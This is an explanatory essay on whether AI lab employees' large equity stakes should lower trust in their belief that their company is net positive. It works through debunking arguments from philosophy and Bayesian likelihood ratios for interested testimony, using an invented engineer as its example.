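# Should We Discount Beliefs That People Are Paid to Hold? Financial and Social Stakes in AI Lab Employees' Views of Their Companies

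## What is the claim that people believe what they are paid to believe?

People often dismiss an opinion by pointing to the pay of whoever holds it. The best-known version comes from the American novelist and socialist Upton Sinclair, who said it is hard to make a man understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". Critics now make the same charge against employees of frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models. Many of these employees believe that their own company does more good than harm, and many stand to make a great deal of money if it prospers. Whether the money is a reason to trust the belief less depends on exactly what the charge is, which is unclear from Sinclair's sentence.

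Sinclair used the line regularly in speeches during his 1934 campaign as the Democratic candidate for governor of California. It appeared in print a month after he lost. O'Toole (2017), in *It is difficult to get a man to understand something*, traced it to the San Francisco Chronicle of 11 December 1934, which was running Sinclair's account of the campaign in instalments. Sinclair also published the account as a book, *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked* (1935), and the quotation collection WIST (2020) places the line in chapter 20.

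Sinclair's targets were the editors and publishers of California's big newspapers, who would not take his programme, End Poverty in California, seriously. It promised pensions of $50 a month for the elderly and disabled, and a network of state-run co-operatives in which 700,000 unemployed people would make goods and exchange them without cash. Gregory (1994), a historian who introduced the reprint of Sinclair's *I, Candidate for Governor*, describes a press campaign against him of a viciousness "almost without parallel", so he had some cause for complaint. But he also made the charge against anybody who disagreed. In a speech quoted in the reprint, he told audiences that nobody but "a lunatic - or a hireling" would question the plan. Gregory notes that both mainstream economists and orthodox Socialists called the co-operatives unworkable, and the Socialists had no publisher's salary to protect.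 Pay may well have shaped the editors' view, but the plan could still have been a bad one.

Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* traces the idea back before Sinclair to the populist politician William Jennings Bryan, who held in 1893 that it is useless to argue with a man whose opinion rests on "a personal or pecuniary interest", and that one can only outvote him. Bryan's wording is rightly broader than Sinclair's, because a stake, in the sense that matters here, is anything a person gains or loses depending on what they believe or say, including status, friendship and self-image as well as money. Bryan also openly concluded that one may stop arguing with such people, but that conclusion needs more support than he or Sinclair gave it.

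### Lying, silence, motivated reasoning and selection

Nell, an invented example, is an engineer who has worked at a frontier lab for three years and holds a lot of its equity, which is pay in company shares. A friend asks her whether the world is better off because her company exists. Sinclair's remark could mean at least four things about her answer.

Nell may be lying. She may think the company is making the world more dangerous but say yes anyway because she wants to keep her job and does not want the friend repeating her doubts.

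Nell may be keeping quiet about her concerns. She tells her friend about a hospital that uses the company's models to read scans, but leaves out the internal argument about a rushed release that has been bothering her for a month. Everything she says is true, but her friend goes home with a false picture of the company.

Nell may instead be sincere, but believe what she says because of her stake. In this case, she arrived undecided. Over three years she looked for mistakes in what the company's critics wrote and reassurance in what its defenders wrote, found plenty of both, and ended up convinced. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

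Finally, Nell may have believed it all along. She applied because she thought the company was good for the world, and her interviewers liked that about her. In that case, her pay did not change her belief, and the agreement among her colleagues is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who joins, gets hired or stays.

Strictly, only motivated reasoning fits the claim that people believe what they are paid to believe. Lying and silence concern what people say, and under selection people hold the belief before they are paid. Sinclair himself was inconsistent. His verb, "understand", suggests a sincere failure to see. But in *Depression Island*, a stage satire he wrote for the campaign, one of three castaways comes to own the island, starts a newspaper and hires the second to write editorials telling the third that God ordained the social system. The second castaway has already tried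 to persuade the third to take the island back, so he is writing what he does not believe.

The differences matter because different evidence bears on each. An anonymous survey would reveal whether Nell was lying, since she could answer honestly without risk, but it would not expose motivated reasoning, because she would give the same answer in private that she gave at dinner. Former colleagues with nothing left to lose might supply what she left out. A record of her opinions from before she applied would help to show selection. The four can easily occur together. A believer might take the job, grow more certain than the evidence warrants, and say nothing about the rushed release.

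### The belief that one's own lab is net positive

Nell's friend asked whether the company is net positive, meaning whether the world is better in expectation with it than without it. "In expectation" means averaging over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A company can therefore turn out fine or end in disaster whether or not it is net positive.

People easily confuse this claim with others. A lab can be more careful than its rivals and still make things worse by adding another competitor to the race. Its products can be useful to millions of customers even if the risk the lab adds outweighs that benefit. Nell's own project could do good even if the company as a whole does harm.

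Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10 per cent if the company had never existed. Nell thinks the company has pushed the whole industry towards safer methods, and puts the chance at 9 per cent. A critic thinks it has mostly sped everyone up, and puts the chance at 11 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe outweighs everything else, this two-point difference means they disagree about whether the company should exist, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell who is right.

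This leaves a lot of room for a stake to influence what someone believes. The comparison is with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. The same researchers might have built much the same models somewhere else, and that might have taken them six months longer or three years. Feedback is also slow. An engineer whose bonus depends on her code finds out whether it works when she runs it, but one who thinks her employer lowers the risk of catastrophe may wait decades. Even a good outcome wouldn't show that she was right, because the chance of a good outcome is 89% by the critic's numbers.

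There are also respectable arguments on both sides. The dispute is sharpest at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in an essay quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that refusing to build advanced AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, that building too fast is reckless, and that the company has looked for "a middle way". A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", with labs competing on safety. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over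 safety in September 2026, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters two months later.

Both camps accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Anthropic warned investors of this in its prospectus. They disagree about how one more lab, run by people who worry about the danger, affects the odds of catastrophe. More evidence of danger would therefore not settle their disagreement.

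### How much money is involved

Coxon and the others were protesting on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares at the offer price of $83 a share, an average of roughly $44 million each.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates the value of employees' equity from the prospectus. The prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares that option holders have the right to buy, and about 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. The units had not yet vested, meaning that employees had to complete a period of service before the shares became theirs. Adding the two pools and multiplying by $83 a share gives $232.5 billion. That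 figure doesn't subtract the tax employees would owe or the roughly $5.2 billion they would pay to exercise the options, at an average of $2.91 a share. It also excludes any shares that employees already own outright.

If the $232 billion total included the founders' holdings, the average for everyone else would be much lower. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, put the seven founders' holdings at about $20 billion each and $142 billion together. That would leave $90 billion for everyone else, or about $17 million per person.

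But the founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, hold nearly all of it as issued shares, which the $232 billion does not count. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each founder has between 231 million and 244 million shares, of which 2,185,400 are options ready to exercise and 639,500 are units due to vest soon after the flotation. At $83 each, these options and units come to about $1.6 billion for all seven founders, less than 1 per cent of the $232 billion. The later-vesting grants that Gerut describes would raise the founders' portion to a few per cent at most, so the average for the other employees stays above $40 million.

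Hardly any employee holds the average amount, though. The prospectus gives only company-wide totals, so the distribution has to come from outside estimates. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported estimates by Hill.com that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees passed $100 million. Fore puts the number above $100 million at 400 or more. If these figures are roughly right, close to half the staff have less than $10 million, and the median employee has about $10 million, roughly a quarter of the mean. A few hundred early joiners with very cheap options pull the mean up. The median is the better guide to what a typical employee has at stake in the company, and it is still more than most people earn in a lifetime.

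Employees also could not end their financial interest in the company by selling all their stock at once. Fore reports that those who were not founders could sell up to 10 per cent on the first day of trading and a further 35 per cent after the company announces its 2026 earnings, which leaves more than half for later. The unvested units were worth about $85 billion at the offer price, over a third of the pool, and they vest only if employees stay at the company. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day and had dropped to $85 by the next afternoon, reducing the value of the mean holding by more than $6 million.

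None of this pays Nell for the belief itself, since her shares are worth the same whether she thinks the company is good or bad for the world. Unvested equity rewards her for staying, which is much more comfortable if she thinks the company does good. If pay biases her, this is probably how. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described a more direct pressure to NPR. When staff make a safety decision that hurts profits, he said, the share price will react and investors will push back. His point is about what employees do, and they could give in to that pressure without changing their minds.

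No comparable figure is available for OpenAI. In June 2026 it filed preliminary papers to go public, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had delayed its plans.

### The listener and the employee

Two people have to decide what to make of Nell's stake, and they are in different positions. One is the listener, who might be a friend at dinner, a journalist, a regulator or somebody with a job offer from the same company. The listener cannot tell whether Nell is lying, holding something back, persuading herself or repeating what she thought before she joined, and wants to know how much her "yes" should affect their own view. If it should hardly affect it at all, the listener can still ask other people, some of whom hold no shares, and consider the arguments themselves.

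The other is Nell, who knows whether she is lying and what she left out, and can try to recall what she thought before she applied. She cannot rule out motivated reasoning by introspection, because weighing evidence in a biased way can feel the same as weighing it fairly. She also cannot rely entirely on somebody else's judgement, since she would need her own to choose whom to trust and how much. She may also know things about the company that no outsider does, and it would be a mistake to ignore them. Unlike the friend, who can leave the question open indefinitely, Nell has to decide whether to keep working there.

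## When does the origin of a belief give a reason to doubt it?

Debunking arguments lower confidence in a belief by pointing to how it arose rather than to evidence about its subject. One such argument is that Nell should be less sure that her company is net positive because she has a stake in it. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, starts with an old example from Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon traces justice to a bargain among people too weak to wrong others and get away with it. Freud later attributed belief in God to wishful thinking. Sinclair's line about salaries is another debunking argument.

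### What a debunking argument shows

Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, give a standard version with two premises. Applied to Nell, it goes like this:

1. Nell believes that her company is net positive because of a process that would have led her to believe it whether or not it was true.
2. Anyone who learns that they would hold a belief whether or not it was true should give it up.
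3. Therefore, Nell should give up her belief that the company is net positive.

In their own example, a person thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learns that she has caught a virus that causes this belief. She no longer has any reason to hold it.

The conclusion is about what Nell should believe, and leaves open whether the company does harm. Philosophers distinguish between undercutting and rebutting a belief. New information undercuts a belief if it removes the support for it, and rebuts the belief if it is evidence that the belief is false. *Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2023) gives the example of Carlos, who hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student, then learns that Alice gives everybody an A. Suppose that half of all students are good, and that Carlos had assumed Alice gives As to 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per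 cent of the rest. The A would then have raised the chance that Bob is good from 50 to 80 per cent. Learning that everybody gets an A undercuts Carlos's belief, so he should go back to 50 per cent. To go any lower, he would need rebutting evidence, such as a failed exam.

A person who goes back to the starting point may still have grounds for a view. The woman with the virus has the same ordinary grounds as everyone else for thinking that a walk in the sun is fairly safe. Nell has no such agreed starting point, because informed people who have never worked at a lab also disagree about whether the labs do good. If the argument against her succeeds, she can use only what she can work out about the company without relying on the judgement under suspicion.

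The genetic fallacy is inferring that a claim is false from the origin of someone's belief in it. Sinclair's remark about lunatics and hirelings came close to it. A debunking argument avoids the fallacy if its conclusion is only that the believer lacks justification, which is how Egeland defines a sound one. A critic may tell Nell that she has no good reason to think her company does good, but he commits the fallacy if he adds that the company must therefore do harm.

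An exception would be a drug that made people get yes-or-no questions wrong nearly every time. Learning that you had taken it would be a reason to believe the opposite of whatever you had concluded. But a stake in the company's success pushes Nell towards "yes" whether or not "yes" is right, so it makes her answer less informative without making it evidence for "no".

Premise 2 is too strong. Egeland quotes a counterexample from the philosopher Roger White, in which jurors have fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match against a defendant, and reasonably believe that nobody framed him. They would believe this even if it were false, because a perfect frame-up would have produced the same evidence. They are still entitled to the belief, because a perfect frame-up is so unlikely.

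Bourget and Mendelovici propose a better test, which is about probability. A reason J supports a claim C only if J is more likely to hold when C is true than when C is false:

P(J | C) > P(J | not C)

On their account, a person's justification is debunked exactly when that person learns that this inequality does not hold. It holds for the DNA match as evidence of guilt, since a match is far likelier if the defendant did it, but not for Bob's A, since he would have got one either way. If Nell's reason is that she has thought about the company's case for years and finds it convincing, that supports her belief only if she would have been less likely to find a bad case convincing.

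### Cohen's choice of Oxford

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) builds its account around a case that the philosopher G. A. Cohen described from his own life. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is, such as "some bachelors live in Leeds". Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that, in some sense, he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is "no reason to think that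 the distinction is sound".

Oxford was an irrelevant influence on Cohen's belief, meaning a factor that helped cause it but has no bearing on whether it is true. Nell's equity is the same kind of influence. It may have helped convince her that the company is good for the world, but it is not a reason to think so.

Almost everyone's politics and religion owe something to irrelevant influences, such as where they grew up. If any such influence were enough to discredit a belief, people would have to give up most of what they think. But some irrelevant influences, such as brainwashing, clearly do discredit the beliefs they produce. Cohen never found a way to distinguish the influences that discredit a belief from those that don't, and he suggested putting such "morose meanderings" aside.

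### Dworkin on luck, and the pilot short of oxygen

Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, thought the origin of a belief was no reason to doubt it. If Cohen's reasons for accepting the distinction are bad, he should drop the belief for that reason. If they are good, where he studied does not make them worse, and he should simply "count it as a piece of luck" that his background inclined him towards the truth. Nell could likewise argue that her salary does not make good reasons for her belief any worse.

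Dworkin is right that an argument doesn't get worse because of who accepts it, or why. But Nell has to judge whether her reasons are good, and her judgment may be faulty. Philosophers often illustrate this with a pilot who is short of oxygen. Suppose the pilot is flying alone in an unpressurised plane and works out that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She rechecks her sums and they look right. Then she realises that she has been flying for some time at an altitude where thin air often impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. The altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. But she should still be much less confident that she will make it, even if her sums are correct, because she can't tell from her own reasoning that they are.

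The altimeter reading is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged their evidence, not about the question itself. Checking the sums a third time would hardly help the pilot, since she would be using the same brain. She could instead descend or radio the figures to someone on the ground.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, explains what is wrong with holding a belief just as firmly after learning that its origin may be unreliable. In her example, you solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to slip a drug into your coffee. People who take the drug nearly always get such problems wrong. You might reason that the answer is p, that you concluded p, and that you were therefore probably not drugged. But this assumes that your reasoning was sound, which is the point in doubt. You should instead judge your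 chances as you would have before starting the problem, had you known about the coin toss. If people get the problem right 95 per cent of the time without the drug and 5 per cent with it, your chance of being right is 50 per cent. If the chance of being drugged had been one in a hundred, your chance of being right would have been 94 per cent, and you could more or less have ignored the drug.

Dworkin's view gives the wrong answer in these cases. As Vavova points out, it would allow someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine to go on believing it. Dworkin accepted consequences of this kind, but most people would rather give up the view.

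### White on disagreement

White, who came up with the jury example, doubts that the origin of a belief matters in itself. He thinks learning about it disturbs us only when it alerts us to something else, most often that intelligent people disagree. Cohen, for example, had noticed that the Harvard philosophers thought he was wrong. To test whether disagreement is what worries us, White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that any it did have would reject the distinction. Cohen still seems to have a problem in this case. White says this is because Harvard's professors could evidently make a persuasive case to clever students, so the worry is still about disagreement.

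This would explain why Sinclair's line often adds so little. Nell already knows that many well-informed people think her company is making the world more dangerous. If she has taken their opinion seriously, a reminder about her salary may give her nothing new to consider.

Vavova replies with cases in which nobody disagrees. If a dictator has brainwashed the whole population, there are no dissenters, but a citizen who found out would have good reason to doubt their own beliefs. The mere possibility of dissent doesn't explain this, since somebody could disagree with anything. Cases in which people do disagree are also difficult for White. Suppose ten engineers think the company does good and ten think it does harm, and you learn that somebody has hypnotised the first ten. You should now listen mostly to the other ten, even though the numbers on each side haven't changed. White could reply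 that hypnosis is a known source of error, and that he never denied that known unreliability matters. But then he and Vavova hardly disagree about Nell, since both would ask whether her pay is a sign that she is unreliable on this question.

### Schoenfield on reasonable disagreement

Schoenfield offers more comfort by defending permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. For example, palaeontologists who have read the same papers can reasonably disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. In her version, this is because people have different epistemic standards, or ways of weighing evidence. One person might care more about how simple a theory is, and another about how much it explains.

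In the drugged-coffee case, you might worry that your belief is irrational or that it is false. Schoenfield argues that only the worry about irrationality gives a reason to revise. She imagines somebody who grew up in a religious community and finds the arguments for God convincing, but who would have become an atheist on the same evidence if she had grown up elsewhere. If both responses are rational, she would have ended up with a rational belief either way, so learning about her upbringing gives her no reason to think she reasoned badly. She might still be wrong. But on any question where reasonable people disagree, a person who sets her own reasoning aside has to admit a fair chance of being wrong. If that alone were a reason to give up the belief, nobody could rationally hold a view on such questions, and permissivism would be false.

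Whether a frontier lab is net positive is plausibly a permissive question. The public evidence doesn't require Nell or her critic to change their estimates of the risk. So on Schoenfield's view, Nell could keep her opinion while admitting that her job shaped it.

There are two problems. First, people who worry about their beliefs usually care whether those beliefs are true. The pilot wants to know whether she will run out of fuel, and it would be little comfort to hear that her sums were reasonable. Second, if permissivism implies that Nell can ignore a fair chance of being wrong, some will take that as a reason to reject permissivism.

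The other concerns how people acquire their standards. White asks why a permissivist wouldn't be just as happy to take a pill that gave her one of the two rational beliefs at random. Schoenfield answers that people regard their own standards as the best guide to the truth, so they wouldn't want a pill to replace them. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that this appeal to standards doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Nell's case suggests why. Suppose that before she joined, she gave a lot of weight to abstract arguments about catastrophe, and that after three years at the company she has learned to prefer evidence from products people use. Both ways of weighing evidence may be rational. By Schoenfield's reasoning, Nell should have expected the job, like the pill, to make her a worse judge, but now that her standards have changed, she should be glad she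 took it. It is odd that she can stop worrying just because the change is complete.

Even if permissivism is right, it wouldn't protect a person who breaks her own standards, for instance by demanding strong evidence from critics and accepting weak evidence from friends. Schoenfield suspects something like this of Cohen, whose belief may not have fitted his other beliefs and standards.

### Vavova's test

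Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the belief itself or on the arguments and evidence for it. Being mistaken here includes being biased or overconfident, as well as being wrong.

She introduces the idea with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, find overwhelming support for it, and buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that for half the participants the video contained subliminal cues, which made everyone who saw them misread the data. They won't say which half you were in. You now have evidence of a 50 per cent chance that you were primed, so you can't just reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must have been in the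 half that saw no cues. The experimenter needn't worry. Somebody may have primed her too, just as she may be a brain in a vat, but she has no evidence of it.

By this test, Cohen should have become less confident. He thought that Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, and his years at Oxford didn't change his mind about that. Yet students came out of the two schools with opposite views. If there is a fact of the matter, at least one school was leading its students to a false view, and Cohen had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. If he had known that Harvard's professors were spellbinding and Oxford's were dull, he could have suspected, without assuming anything about the distinction itself, that the Harvard students were the ones swayed by something other than the arguments.

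A stricter rule would require everyone to have independent proof of their own reliability before trusting any of their beliefs. Vavova rejects it because nobody could meet it. Checking all your beliefs would require setting them all aside, which would leave you nothing to check them with.

But her more lenient rule excuses some people too easily. She imagines a Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have no standpoint from which to assess himself, so under the rule he doesn't have to revise his belief in it. This may be fair for a philosopher, but it also means that the more of someone's outlook a belief supports, the safer it is from the test, which would protect a fanatic's central belief. An employee who judged every source on AI by whether it respected her company would be in much the same position.

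The rule also requires little of people who have never considered whether stakes affect judgement, since they may have no reason to think that stakes have affected theirs. Yarandi (2023) gives a partial answer in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. He describes a researcher, Jane, who learns that somebody has replaced documents with forgeries in one of the city's 800 libraries. That isn't enough for her to give up what she found in her own library, but it is a good reason to call the library and ask. When the receptionist tells her that forgeries had replaced more than 90 per cent of its historical documents before Jane started her research, she has to drop her conclusion. Yarandi thinks that many irrelevant influences are like the first piece of news, in that they give a reason to check a belief but not yet to revise it.

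He thinks checking is commendable but not a duty, and that Jane can decline because she has lost interest in the subject. He allows that a person's role may require more of them. Nell's arguably does, since she is helping to build something that both she and her critics think could be catastrophic.

### Does debunking undermine itself?

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan has argued that debunking arguments always defeat themselves. The problem is clearest with a sweeping principle, such as that nobody should hold a belief whose causes have nothing to do with its truth. People might accept this principle because of a persuasive tutor or a sceptical temperament, just as Cohen could have picked up his worries about Oxford while he was there. By the principle's own standard, they should then give it up, which leaves them with no argument against anybody else.

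This is a good objection to the sweeping principle, but Bourget and Mendelovici's work suggests a reply. They argue that debunking requires only the ordinary rule that a reason supports a claim if it is more likely to hold when the claim is true than when it is false, not a special principle about the causes of beliefs. The history of a belief matters when it shows that a supposed reason fails this test, as Alice's grading policy did. Giving up that rule would mean giving up the use of evidence altogether, including the evidence Srinivasan's objection relies on.

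Vavova's rule also avoids undermining itself, though not as completely. It requires a specific reason to suspect error, so the mere fact that belief in the rule has a history doesn't count against it. But philosophers disagree about the rule, perhaps partly depending on who taught them. If so, its supporters should be somewhat less sure of it. That would weaken the case against Nell a little without removing it, just as a pilot with doubts about an altimeter still shouldn't ignore the reading.

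A more practical danger is that people apply debunking unevenly. In five experiments, Plunkett and colleagues tested when people think that a scientific explanation of a belief counts against it. In one, 173 adults read about a man whose brain scan showed activity in a certain region when he stated a belief. If they read that the region was active mostly during false beliefs, they thought he should become less confident, which is reasonable. But in another, people were more sceptical of an explanation for their own beliefs when it appealed to a malfunction, and less sceptical of such an explanation for beliefs they opposed. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has written about this temptation to debunk opponents. Someone who tells Nell that she believes what she is paid to believe may accept that explanation because he already disagrees with her.

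### Applying the test to a salary

To apply Vavova's test, Nell first has to set aside her belief that the company is net positive and her arguments for it. She can't reason that the company makes the industry safer, so her equity pushed her in the right direction. That would be like congratulating herself on having seen the video without the cues.

Nell then has to look at what is left and ask how likely a person in her position is to be mistaken. She knows that she has a salary and a lot of equity, but this alone shows only that she could be biased, as the experimenter could be primed, not that she probably is. Nearly every working adult earns a salary, and a bridge engineer who believes that her employer's bridge will stand is usually right.

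It becomes evidence of error when she adds the generalisation that people with stakes like hers tend to misjudge questions like this one. We have to check that generalisation against experiments and the record of other professions. The kind of question matters as well as the size of the stake, since Nell gets so little feedback on this one. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi has raised the same worry about bias in beliefs that win social approval.

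She could also look for signs of bias in her own case. Her view of the company may have improved in the month she received a large grant of shares, although she had learned nothing new, or she may check the footnotes only in articles that criticise it. Either would be independent evidence, because she can notice it without deciding whether the company does good.

The best evidence would be a comparison like Cohen's. For example, a lottery might send half of 200 equally able and equally undecided engineers to a frontier lab and the other half to companies that make hospital software. Three years later, 80 of the 100 at the lab think the lab is net positive, and only 40 of the others do. The lottery rules out a selection effect, so the job caused the difference, and about half of the believers at the lab would not have been believers if they had been sent to make hospital software. Labs do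 not hire by lottery, and even this result would leave open whether the lab engineers changed their minds because of what they saw there. Cohen didn't face that question, because he had no reason to think that Oxford had given him better evidence than Harvard would have.

Finally, Nell has to decide how far to revise her confidence. Vavova gives no formula, but a simple model shows the range. Suppose the claim starts at 50 per cent, a careful person with Nell's information would judge it correctly 70 per cent of the time, and a person whose stake determined her answer would say "yes" regardless. If Nell were certain that her stake had no effect, she should be 70 per cent confident. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it determined her answer, she should be 66 per cent confident, and if the chance is 50 per cent, 57. A modest suspicion of bias therefore justifies only a modest change. The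 stronger her suspicion, the closer she should move to 50 per cent, where she would be if she had never thought about the question, but even certainty of bias should not take her lower.

### Better evidence or biased weighing

A stake can also make someone better informed. Yarandi gives the example of a father who promises his child an expensive toy for learning how the litmus test works. The child experiments and learns that vinegar turns the paper red. He wouldn't believe this without the bribe, but nobody would tell him to doubt it, because the bribe got him to look at the paper and had no effect on its colour.

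Nell's pay may have done the same for her. It drew her to a job where she has read test results and sat through arguments about releases that outsiders never hear about. If those convinced her, she does believe in the company because of her salary, but that is no more worrying than the toy. If she saw nothing that outsiders haven't, and simply came to find the critics tiresome, her salary is much more like the cues in the video.

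Bourget and Mendelovici go further and argue that good evidence can justify a belief even if it had a bad origin. In their example, a random cosmic event gives Gabby the unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red, before she has ever heard of Gala apples. She later sees plenty of red ones. When she learns about the cosmic event, she needn't doubt that Gala apples are red, because the apples she has seen are enough to support the belief. But the event didn't affect Gabby's eyesight, whereas Nell's stake may have biased the judgement she uses to assess the evidence about her company, so she can't be as sure as Gabby that the evidence is as good as it looks.

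Nell can partly check her judgment by showing her evidence to somebody with no stake in the question. If it leaves them unmoved, she has probably been giving it too much weight. If they agree with her, she has more reason to trust how she weighed the evidence, but not how she collected it. Over three years she may have looked up every reply to the critics and none of the critics' replies to those. In that case, every document in her folder could be accurate and still mislead an impartial reader who saw nothing else. The reader would also need to know what she had searched for and when she had stopped looking.

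## How much should a listener discount what an interested party says?

Nell's friend asked her a question over dinner, and Nell said yes. The friend has no documents to check, and both of them know that Nell owns a lot of the company's shares. A short calculation helps show how much her answer should change the friend's view. The calculation is the same whether Nell is lying, has talked herself into believing it, or has believed in the company since before she applied.

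### The likelihood ratio of a "yes"

The likelihood ratio of a statement is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, and 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

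Suppose the friend starts out 50 per cent confident that the lab is net positive. An employee asked whether it is would say "yes" with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.80 if it is not. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is therefore 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.19:1 and raises the friend's confidence to about 54 per cent. If the employee had said "no", the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.20, or a quarter, and the friend's confidence would have dropped to 20 per cent.

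These numbers are invented, but they would arise in a workforce where three-quarters of the staff say yes whatever the truth is and the remaining quarter judge the question correctly 80 per cent of the time. Most of the people who say yes would have said it anyway, so their answer is very weak evidence. Anyone who says no must belong to the quarter who judge the question, which makes that answer more informative.

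It is fair for the friend to move 4 points for agreement and 30 for dissent. The friend should expect a "yes" seven times out of eight, so seven small rises balance one large fall. Someone who moved as far for a "yes" as for a "no" would give the lab too much credit for an answer its employees were very likely to give.

Nell's stake hasn't made her dissent better evidence than anyone else's. An outsider who judged correctly 80 per cent of the time would also bring the friend's estimate to 20 per cent by saying no. But unlike Nell's "yes", the outsider's would bring it to 80 per cent.

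### What the result depends on

Other assumptions give different answers, again for a friend who starts at 50 per cent:

| Chance of "yes" if net positive | Chance of "yes" if not | Friend after "yes" | Friend after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |

The value of agreement depends mostly on how often employees would praise a lab that does harm, shown in the second column. If half of them would refuse, a "yes" is fairly good evidence. The value of dissent is more sensitive to small changes, because it depends on the ratio of two small numbers. Raising the chance that somebody criticises a good lab from 5 to 10 per cent, perhaps because a few people have quarrelled with their managers, moves the friend's figure after a "no" from 20 to 33 per cent. If employees say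 no equally often whether or not the lab does harm, a "no" is not evidence either way.

Nobody can look these probabilities up. A survey might find that 90 per cent of a lab's staff call it net positive, but the friend also needs to know how many would say so if the opposite were true, which no survey can measure. Medical research allows a little more comparison. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. If both groups were testing equally good drugs, a favourable report from a company would be weak evidence. But companies may have chosen more promising drugs to test, in which case the discount should be smaller.

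A stake can even be a reason to trust someone more. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports two experiments in which American adults judged recommendations for credit cards, houses and medicines. In the first, with 626 participants, the adviser's referral bonus for a credit card was $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The bigger the bonus, the less people believed the card was good, although they discounted a partner's or close friend's advice less than a stranger's. In the second, with 555 participants, the adviser split the bonus with the customer, and a bigger bonus made people trust the advice more.

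So the friend should ask whose interests Nell's stake lines up with. Nell would suffer from an AI catastrophe like everyone else, which gives her a reason to care about getting the answer right. But the shares are hers alone, and they pay out if the company prospers, even if it also makes the world more dangerous. Her large holding might reassure the friend about buying shares too, but not about whether the company should exist.

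### Statements against interest

Courts have long assumed that people don't tell lies that harm themselves. American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the trial that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true". A report by New Jersey Courts quotes the official note on the rule, which assumes that people do not say damaging things about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true".

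Having something to lose deters employees from dissenting if they are lying or only half convinced. Suppose it deters nearly everyone, so that 1 per cent of employees would say no if the lab were net positive and 10 per cent would if it were not. A "no" then has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 10, which lowers the friend's probability that the lab is net positive to 9 per cent. In this case the stake makes an employee's dissent better evidence than an outsider's, because employees wait until they are surer before they speak.

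The rule is about sincerity, though, and a sincere critic can be wrong. The Rules therefore also require corroboration when a statement that exposes its speaker to criminal liability is offered in a criminal case.

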